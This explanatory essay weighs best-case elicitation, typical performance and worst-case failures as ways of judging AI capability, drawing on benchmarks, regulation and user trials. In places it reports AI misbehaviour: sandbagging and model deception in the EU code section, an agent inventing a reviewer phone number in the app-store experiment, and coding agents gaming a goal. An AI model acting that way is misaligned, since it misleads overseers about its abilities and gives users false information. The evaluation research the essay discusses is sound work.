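# Should AI Capability Be Judged by Worst-Case Failures, Typical Outputs or Best-Case Elicitation?

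## Three ways to summarise what an AI system does

An AI system's capability is what it can do on a stated family of tasks under stated conditions. Developers, buyers and regulators infer it from test results, which vary. The same system can solve a hard problem once, do mediocre work most of the time and fail on something easy. Anyone summarising these results has to use the best, typical or worst performance, and people disagree about which should be called capability.

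A test of office work shows how much the summaries can differ. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) wrote 507 customer-service and support tasks, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. Each language model worked as an agent, meaning it could call software tools and talk with a simulated user over several turns. A program then compared the company's database with the state it should have reached, and failed any attempt that left out a change, got one wrong or made an extra one. Every model tried every task 20 times.

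GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, completed 231 of the tasks on all 20 attempts, 147 on none, and the other 129 on some. Each of the five lines of business had a mix of successes and failures, with average success rates between 47% and 72%. An enthusiast can report that GPT-6 Astra can do 71% of these tasks, since it completed 360 of them at least once, while a sceptic can report that it is dependable on only 46%. A manager who wants to know how an ordinary attempt will go needs the average, which is 58%. All three figures are correct and come from the same 10,140 attempts.

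### Why the results vary

Some of the variation is due to chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software that runs the model usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. One different token early on can lead to a different plan. The effect is larger in agents because each step builds on the results of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that mistakes can compound.

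An agent's behaviour also depends on how its instructions are worded. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents industrial data to analyse, where some checks fail and make the next analysis invalid. Telling GPT-6 Astra that it could stop, and that a justified stop counted as finishing the job, changed how often it stopped instead of carrying on. Users vary their wording without meaning to. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) keep the task fixed and change the simulated user's personality, reasoning that an impatient, sceptical customer and a patient one produce different conversations about the same $50 transfer.

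*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of the work so far. Many researchers call this code a scaffold. The same model in two scaffolds makes two different agents, so a test score measures the model and scaffold together.

Computing resources can change a score even when the model, scaffold and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that success rates on a programming benchmark rose as engineers loosened the memory and processor limits and changed nothing else. On a task that required fitting a statistical model, some language models began by installing a large collection of standard data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but with little memory it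 crashes the run before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. The engineers also noticed, without measuring it, that pass rates drifted with the time of day, probably because busy servers answer more slowly.

Finally, the model may change, since companies release new versions and retrain old ones for special purposes. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore separate a system's identity (its name, its version, and whether anyone has trained it further) from its operating context. The context includes the temperature, the tools, the limit on tokens or queries, and whether testers used a programming interface or a finished product. Readers need both to tell which system a score describes.

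### Two meanings of "best" and two of "worst"

Results vary by chance even under one fixed setup, while the other sources of variation make results differ between setups. "Best performance" could therefore refer to the best run under one setup or to the setup that performs best.

Best-case performance can mean the best of several runs under fixed conditions, such as the best of 20 attempts at a task. It can also mean performance under the best conditions found through elicitation, a term researchers use to mean a search over prompts, tools, computing time and perhaps further training. Running the system more times can't replace that search. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measures the two separately, with one number for how many attempts an agent gets and another for how many rounds of interaction with its environment each attempt allows. If a task needs at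 least five rounds, an agent limited to four will fail however many attempts it gets, but may succeed in one attempt with six. Similarly, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) stress in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that success over repeated runs of the current model neither predicts nor limits what the model could achieve after more training.

"Worst performance" has the same double meaning. It can mean the worst ordinary run, when nobody is trying to cause a failure, or the result on an input chosen to cause one. Agarwal and colleagues test for the second by taking a snapshot of an agent partway through a task and continuing from that point many times, with and without interference. They may corrupt a stored record, insert a "cancel my request" message in the user's name, make the refund tool return an error, or delay the system until it times out. An agent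 could pass every ordinary run and still fail when one of these things happens.

"Worst" can refer to how often a system fails or to how much harm a failure does. In the office tasks, an agent that looks up a refund and forgets to issue it scores zero, and so does an agent that refunds the wrong customer, so even a careful count of successes cannot distinguish the two failures.

### pass@k and pass^k

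Two measures describe the best and the worst of repeated ordinary runs. Take one task, and let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds under a fixed setup. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the probability that all of them succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless p is 0 or 1. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average across its tasks.

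One imaginary system succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| System | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 80% | above 99.99% | about 17% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Both systems have the same average. With the first, a user who can recognise a good answer and try again will nearly always get one, but a user who needs eight successes in a row usually won't get them. Trying again doesn't help with the second, but its results are predictable once the user knows which tasks it can do.

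These two systems are the extremes. Any system that averages 80% has a pass^8 between 17% and 80% and a pass@8 of at least 80%, depending on how unevenly its successes are spread across the tasks. The average alone is not enough to calculate either measure. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives the right pass^8 for the first system but a figure almost five times too low for the second, which is why Milletarì and Kundu compute the measures for each task and then average them.

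The spread also affects how far to trust the average itself. Suppose a test has M tasks, drawn at random from some wider population, and N runs of each. In Milletarì and Kundu's analysis the variance of the measured average is

(v + q/N) / M

where v is the variance of the success probabilities from task to task, and q is the average of p(1 − p), the variance from run to run within a task. For the first imaginary system v is 0 and q is 0.16, and for the second it is the other way round. On a test of 100 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error of the first system's average is then a little under one percentage point, and that of the second is four. Extra runs do nothing for the second system. Only extra tasks help, and they have to resemble the work that people actually want done, since no amount of repetition corrects an unrepresentative set of tasks.

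Real systems with similar averages can rank very differently by their best run and by their consistency. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 57% on the office tasks, about a point below GPT-6 Astra. Over 20 runs, Kimi-K3 completed 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 360. But Kimi-K3 completed only 68 tasks every time, compared with 231 for GPT-6 Astra.

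Evaluators never know p, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. The standard method uses every possible group of k runs. Suppose a task succeeded in 16 runs out of 20. There are 125,970 ways to pick eight of those runs, and 12,870 of them contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is about 10%. Since only four runs failed, every group of eight contains a success, and the estimate of pass@8 is 100%. A simpler method replaces p with 16/20 and gives 17% for pass^8, so two papers can report different values of pass^8 for the same runs. The simpler estimate is too high on average, but Li and colleagues use it because the standard estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so barely distinguishes between models on hard tasks.

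Neither method can prove that a task will always succeed or always fail. A task with a 95% chance of success succeeds on all 20 attempts about 36% of the time, and one with a 5% chance fails all 20 just as often, so GPT-6 Astra may be able to complete some of the 147 tasks it never completed. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, also states that pass^k gives the chance that k fresh attempts all succeed only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays fixed. A server fault that spoils an afternoon of runs means the attempts aren't independent, and an overnight update to the model changes the setup. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), related work often reports only pass@1, too often from a single run.

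### Maximum performance, typical performance and competence

Psychologists faced a version of this problem decades earlier, in deciding whom to hire. The American psychologist Lee Cronbach divided selection tests into two kinds. A test of maximum performance, such as an intelligence test or an examination, encourages candidates to earn the best score they can. A test of typical performance investigates "not what the person can do but what he does" (Cronbach, quoted in Klehe and Latham, 2008, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*). In Cronbach's example, an employer cares whether an employee stays courteous in daily work, when not on best behaviour.

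In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli carried the distinction over from tests to the job itself. They gave three conditions for maximum performance, which Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, restate:

- the workers know that someone is assessing them;
- they know of an instruction to do their best, and accept it;
- the assessment is short enough for them to keep their attention on the task.

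Typical performance is the average over a long period in which workers are barely aware of being assessed and have not been told to do their best. The conditions that separate it from maximum performance rest on a theory that performance depends on ability and motivation, and that motivation involves choosing to work on the task, choosing how hard to work, and keeping it up. Being watched leads workers to choose the task, accepting an instruction to do their best leads them to work hard, and a short assessment hardly tests persistence. With everyone highly motivated, the remaining differences in performance should mostly reflect ability, though this has to be tested by experiment. Sackett and colleagues also treated typical and maximum performance as ends of a continuum, so a situation is only more or less "maximum" than another.

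The second condition is hard to check. *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence* applies the three conditions to its own test and acknowledges that, although all the participants knew they were supposed to make their best effort, nothing guarantees that they did.

Maximum performance, in Sackett and colleagues' sense, requires different conditions from everyday work. In that respect it is closer to what an AI developer gets by elicitation than to the best of several ordinary runs. Klehe and Latham fault earlier studies for treating the highest score a worker happened to reach under everyday conditions as a measure of the maximum. Such a score is more like pass@k. The likeness to elicitation is only partial, because the three conditions change a person's effort but not their knowledge or skill, whereas elicitation may give a system new tools, more computing time or further training.

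The linguist Noam Chomsky made a different distinction, between competence and performance, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language. Performance is the use of the language in actual situations, where it is affected by limited memory, lapses of attention and slips of the tongue. For example, English grammar permits the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked", yet most readers get lost halfway through. With time and a pencil, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse and the mouse squeaked, because they know the grammar and were limited only by working memory. Researchers now use "competence" more widely, for any underlying ability as distinct from how it shows on a particular occasion, and van Duijn and colleagues include the distinction in their chapter on cognition in language-model agents.

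Cronbach's two categories, maximum and typical performance, both count as performance in Chomsky's distinction between performance and competence. An observer can record either one under the right conditions, but has to infer competence. Even maximum performance can understate or overstate competence. A pupil who understands long multiplication will still fail to multiply two six-digit numbers without paper, even when trying as hard as possible. Another pupil who has memorised the answer sheet will get full marks without understanding multiplication.

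## The case for judging by the best performance that can be drawn out

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside testers, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reminded people trying it that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling a model means running it and reading what it writes. Gwern added that when GPT-3 had seemed unable to do something, a different prompt or different settings nearly always worked in the end.

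The case for judging a system by its best performance follows from what "can" means. A system can do a task if at least one way of running it succeeds, so a single success proves that it can. Proving that it can't is much harder, because each failure rules out only the prompt and settings that produced it, and there are far too many others to try. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^47 different ten-token prompts.

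In an essay on GPT-3, Gwern compares testing a model to testing a child's intelligence. Nobody gets a top score by accident, but a child who is frightened, bored or weak in the language of the test can easily get a low one, and a competent psychologist rules out these causes before trusting a low score. Some early critics of GPT-3 tested the wrong model. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong by trying them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose makers had retrained the model on adventure stories. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

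Gwern thinks it is reasonable to suspect a real limit if a model still fails after critics have looked for faults in the prompt, checked the sampling settings, seen where the answers go wrong and tried several strategies. Testers can also look at the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. Gwern did this with GPT-3 on a parity task, which asks whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The probabilities of the two answers stayed almost exactly equal however many worked examples the prompt contained. That is better evidence of inability than a run of wrong answers, because a model with some grasp of the task would have given the right answer a higher probability.

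### What counts as reliable success

The first half of the maxim also needs a qualification, because a system can succeed by luck. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of writing anything a language model writes. Suppose someone asks it for the sum of 23 and 34, and "57" is one of 51,000 tokens. Over 51,000 attempts, UNIFORM has a 63% chance of giving the right answer at least once, but nobody would say that it can add.

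The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of questions when it "tries". These conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and the rest of the scaffold. They don't assume that models have intentions, so they count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task.

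They suggest a test for this. If a model is adding, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does. The answer should go from 57 to 58 if 23 + 34 is changed to 24 + 34, but stay at 57 if the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to answer 57 whatever the question fails the first check, and a model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, though either might answer the original question correctly without adding. The same method exposes a model that has memorised a benchmark, since it will do much worse on new questions of the same kind.

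An evaluator following this account would ask the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts to answer, and look for conditions under which the rest are reliably right. Suppose a model under the best prompt refuses 30 questions out of 100 and answers 63 of the other 70 correctly. The model would score 63% on an ordinary benchmark, but the evaluator would use its accuracy on the questions it attempted, which is 90%. Harding and Sharadin warn that such a figure is weaker evidence when the model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

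The difference matters most for safety training, which uses people's ratings to discourage harmful answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries to write, for example, hate speech, not how well it can write it. They point out that a little further training can undo the effect and that suitable prompts get around it. A perfect version of the training, after which no prompt could ever make the model try, is a problem for their account. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and borrow an amendment from the philosophy of human abilities. The amended test is whether any action practically available to the model would lead to success.

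The word "reliably" supports judging a model under its best conditions, but not by its best run. Only one set of conditions has to work, so failures under poor prompts don't count against a model. When comparing models, Harding and Sharadin would give each one the prompts that suit it, even if the prompts differ. Occasional successes, however, would not be enough to show that a model has an ability. Kimi-K3 completed nearly all the office tasks at least once but few of them every time. But counting only the tasks it completed every time could understate its ability, because a better scaffold might make it reliable on many more.

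The account leaves open how reliable a model has to be. Harding and Sharadin say the threshold depends on the ability, and that a single situation in which a model does something harmful may be cause for concern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) defines capability separately for each problem. A problem is within a model's capability if the probability of solving it is at least δ, and out of reach if the probability is below some tiny number ε. Problems in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning. This excludes lucky guesses, but δ can be any number above 0 and up to 1, so someone who sets it at 0.05 will disagree with someone who sets it at 0.95 about most of what an inconsistent model can do.

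Sometimes a user can turn an occasional success into a reliable one. If a model solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts, a scaffold that makes 100 attempts and keeps any correct answer will solve it 99.4% of the time. This requires an easy way to recognise a correct answer. Someone trying to break into a computer usually has one, because they can see whether the attack worked, but someone asking for legal advice usually doesn't. The check also mustn't solve the problem itself. UNIFORM would eventually get every sum right if it checked its guesses with a calculator, but only because the calculator can add.

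### Why risk assessment needs an upper bound

An attacker who gets a refusal or a useless answer will keep trying. He can rewrite the prompt, add tools, pay for more computing time or, if he has the model's weights, train it further, and he needs only one of these to work. The average result for ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to what he could achieve. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* accordingly calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

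European rules take the same approach. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing is voluntary. The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk" and names four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and humans losing control of a model.

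Companies that sign the code must adopt a safety framework that sets out tiers of risk and the safeguards for each. They must assess a model fully before putting it on the market. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the company may place the model in too low a tier and release it with too few safeguards. The code therefore requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test than it could). The code's examples of elicitation methods are changing the computing time, rate limits, scaffold and tools, writing better prompts, and training the model further.

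At a minimum, the code also requires testers to be as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also set the model up the way the company expects customers to use it, for example with equivalent tools. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents cites this passage among the rules that cover a model's use as an agent.

Good elicitation takes time and money, and the code says what testers should have:

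- access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards;
- enough time, with 20 working days given as a suitable minimum for most risks and methods;
- enough computing power for long runs and repeats;
- engineers who can find and fix software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

Companies can run lighter tests during development without meeting these standards.

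The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these requirements with what eight companies reported about their own tests. It records practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 scores in tests of knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 suits a threat where one success could be enough. The comparison covers 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have since been superseded. It also relies on company disclosures, so a gap may mean that a company did little elicitation or that it published little about it.

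Gwern's maxim creates a difficulty for all such testing. A risk assessor wants an upper bound on what a model can do, but the best result that testers find is a lower bound, since someone else may find a better method. It works as an upper bound on what attackers can achieve only if the testers have searched at least as well as the attackers will, which is why it matters that the code ties the testers' skill to that of likely misusers. Even a careful search can go out of date when someone invents a better scaffold for the same model. And if a model solves nearly every task in a test, the result sets no upper limit.

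Ordinary users may never see the performance that a team of specialists gets after 20 days of work. Harding and Sharadin deal with this by separating a model's general abilities from its abilities in a particular deployment. A customer using a chatbot on a website can change only the prompt, so what the product can do for that customer depends on the best prompt the customer could write. In some customer-service systems, people can't write a prompt at all and must choose questions from a menu. A perfect content filter would stop the product from producing hate speech, though the model inside it still could. High performance under expert elicitation is evidence of what the model can do, which matters to a regulator worried that someone will steal the model and remove the filter. A buyer, who needs to know what the product can do, may learn little from it.

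### Expensive successes as early warnings

The other practical argument is that testing for the best case would give companies and governments time to prepare. Many people may soon be able to do cheaply what a system can do today at great expense and under favourable conditions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues make this argument in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* and introduce CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers plan to test it on a series of real tasks.

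Kapoor and colleagues use "open-world evaluation" to mean a trial of an agent on one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, with people studying the record of what it did. Ordinary benchmarks need many tasks that a computer can grade. Developers can train models on tasks of this kind, so high scores may exaggerate what a model can do elsewhere. Scores can also be too low, because a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots) may stop an agent that could have done the rest of the job. Running hundreds of tasks also leaves less money for each. Kapoor and colleagues argue that measuring average performance requires a large set of tasks, but that someone looking for the limit of what agents can do should spend more on fewer tasks.

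For the first CRUX experiment, in 2026, the team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the other steps, such as signing the app, posting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with control of a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 of computing. The team made two practice runs, neither of which involved Apple's submission system, and fixed the faults they found.

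In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent made two errors. It couldn't find the login details the team had given it, so a person had to step in. It also invented a telephone number for Apple's reviewers when it should have asked for a real one. Apple didn't notice the fake number, and the team missed it at first. The app works, except for a sound switch that does nothing.

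People intervened five times, which raises the question of how much of the work was the agent's. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the interventions to Apple's requirements or to flaws in their own setup. For example, Apple blocks automated clicks on some security prompts, and someone had to restart the scaffold after it crashed. They allow such help because they want to know whether the agent can do the substance of the task, and a spammer could just as easily log in or restart a program for an agent. They told the agent it could hand over things like CAPTCHAs, but that they would count unnecessary requests for help. They concede that it is hard to separate an agent's performance from the help it receives, and recommend recording when, why and how people step in.

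Whether the help matters depends on what it supplies. Restarting a crashed program gives the agent no knowledge of how to publish an app. In another experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed on their own, producing solutions that only gamed the goal, but one succeeded with human guidance. That result shows what an expert and an agent can do together, so the agent shouldn't get sole credit. For some purposes the joint result is the important one. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model even if the model couldn't create it by itself.

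The app cost about $1,000, but a spammer publishing thousands could probably pay much less for each. Building and submitting it cost only about $25, and nearly all the rest went on waking the agent every five minutes for ten days to check whether Apple had replied. During the run the agent found a cheaper way to keep track of its work, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Even at $3 an hour, ten days of waiting would cost $720, so a spammer would have to check less often. OpenClaw normally wakes an agent every 30 minutes, which would cut the $720 to $120 if the cost is proportional to the number of checks. The eight hours of setup are needed only once. Kapoor and colleagues thought the threat real enough to warn Apple four weeks before publishing.

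Some best-case results cost much more than this. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions for a computer. Such expensive results still matter for risk, since a government or a criminal group could afford them. But their value as an early warning depends on how fast the price will fall, which one experiment can't show.

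One experiment also can't show how often an agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues concede that a sample of one is hard to reproduce, and that chance differences between runs may be larger than the differences between agents, so such trials are unsuitable for ranking agents. Since Apple raised no objections, the trial also didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection. Still, a single success is informative, because an agent with a success rate below 5% would have been unlikely to succeed on its only full attempt. (This argument would fail if the team had left other attempts out of its report.) Even a 5% success rate might be enough for a spammer. At $25 an attempt, each published app would cost about $500, excluding setup and monitoring. A company that wanted an agent to publish its apps on schedule would need a far higher success rate, and would have to run the agent many more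 times to confirm it.

A result that impresses forecasters can still disappoint users. Carlini's compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, yet users complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", a beginner's first program, without extra setup. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about the project because what it was measuring hadn't been clearly stated. The project was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software ready for other people to use. Kapoor and colleagues also report from earlier work that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy, so an early warning like this may come well before most people can depend on the ability.

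## The case for judging by typical performance

The users who complained about Carlini's compiler wanted to know how well it would work for them. Most people who use or pay for AI want to know the same thing, so they need a measure of typical performance, the average result under ordinary conditions of use. An insurer that gives an agent 10,000 claims to process will gain 10,000 times the average gain per claim, and it can't work out that total from the best claim or the worst one. Forecasts of AI's effects on a whole economy need averages for the same reason.

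Typical performance also doesn't depend on how many attempts a tester makes. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of completing a task on each attempt. A tester who makes five attempts will see at least one success 83% of the time, and a tester who makes 20 will see one 99.9% of the time, so the second is more likely to report that the system can do the task. Worst results have the opposite bias, since more attempts turn up more failures. The expected average is 30% for both testers, and the extra attempts only make the estimate more precise.

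### What a sound measure needs

An average score means little unless the tasks are a sample from a defined population, such as the claims an insurer received last year. Few benchmarks meet this standard. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up*, argues that benchmark designers seldom show that their tasks resemble real work, and that questions within a benchmark are often too alike to count as a random sample of problems. Fodor also cites interviews with 19 analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to make decisions about language models. Most doubted that the scores were a good guide to performance on real tasks.

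A test of typical performance should also define its users and use the settings those users have, because unusual settings can distort the result. Researchers reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, but they had made it choose from options A to D and stopped it from asking questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) later gave five leading models 17 scenarios, both in this exam style and as messages like those a patient might write. They concluded in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the format caused the failures.

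Testers should run each task several times and report a margin of error that accounts for the number of tasks, runs and users. The number of users matters because testers learn less about the public from ten conversations with one person than from one conversation with each of ten people.

### The Oxford trial of medical self-assessment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) shows how far typical use can fall below test results. For this trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

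Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned 340 of them to use GPT-4o, 343 to use Llama 3 and 314 to use Command R+. The other 301, the control group, could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant did one or two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times.

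| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used them named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they had. The control group did better, at 47%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group and below the 56.3% for the models alone.

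The table shows that much of the loss came before the participants gave their answers. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, and they often missed it because they lacked information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The rest of the loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The participants' final lists were hardly better, with 38.7% of the conditions correct.

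The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The 94.9% is an average over 1,800 responses, not a best-case figure. It precisely measures how well the models do when given a complete description written by doctors, which few users ask about.

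Cheaper tests without human users also predicted real users' results poorly. On licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores.

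The trial is an imperfect sample of ordinary use. The participants were not ill, and worry might change what a patient says or does. The trial also used only ten scenarios. If success rates differed between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average over ten randomly chosen scenarios would have a standard error of about six points, however many people took part. All three models are also now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users would too.

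A larger trial could help answer that. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and compared the Chinese model DeepSeek with an internet search engine. It ended in July 2025, but its results have not yet appeared.

A study in *The Lancet* in October 2026 did use real patients. At a clinic in Boston, 98 people described their symptoms to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that in more than half of cases, the chatbot's suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds. But the study had no comparison group, as Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories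 from 98 real patients* (2026) points out, so it can't show whether the chatbot made patients better off.

### METR's trials with software developers

The research organisation METR (2026) has run two trials that measure typical performance by the time people take to finish their work. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Dubach notes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that the developers believed AI had made them faster.

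This design meets most of the requirements for a sound measure. The developers chose real tasks and worked on them in their usual way, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. The result applies to experienced developers working on familiar code with early-2025 tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

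The tools had changed between the trials, as more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. But the people and tasks had changed too. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

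METR concludes that the new data are unreliable and probably understate the benefit, since the missing people and tasks are the ones AI was likely to help most. It thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it can't correct for tasks that developers never submitted.

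### Whose use counts as typical

Critics of judging by typical performance can point out that METR's average would have differed with other developers or tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the second trial, estimates a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

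People who use AI heavily may gain much more. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

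Expertise also matters in medicine. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Members of the public in the Oxford trial gained nothing from their models. The two trials used different cases and presented information differently, so expertise may not explain the whole difference, but neither result could safely be applied to the other group.

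Even when everyone agrees on the population, they can average over users or over requests. If 90 occasional users each make five requests a week and get a good result 40% of the time, while ten heavy users each make 100 requests and succeed 80% of the time, the average success rate is 44% across users but 68% across requests. A consumer watchdog would probably want the per-user figure, and a company that pays for each request would want the per-request figure.

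Typical performance also changes as people learn what a system is good for and as developers improve its default settings. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. These are people's own estimates, and METR's staff, who knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial, gave lower ones than any other group. Records of actual use can mislead in a different way, because people learn to give an AI system the jobs it does well, which can raise its success rate even if the system hasn't improved.

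The reply to these objections is that an average should come with a description of the people, tasks and date it covers. Rainfall varies by place and year, but a farmer still needs to know the average for a particular valley. Calling a figure "typical" without saying for whom is a mistake, but it is easy to correct. The drawback is that a figure with such a description is no longer a fact about the model in general, and it needs updating whenever the product or its users change.

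### Rare disasters and early warnings

An average can also look good even when a system occasionally does something terrible. If a medical chatbot gives fatal advice in one conversation out of 10,000, its success rate falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A defender of averages could answer that the average should measure harm as well as count failures. If an ordinary conversation is worth $50 and the fatal one does $10 million of damage, the chatbot loses about $950 per conversation on average, so its typical performance would be rated as poor.

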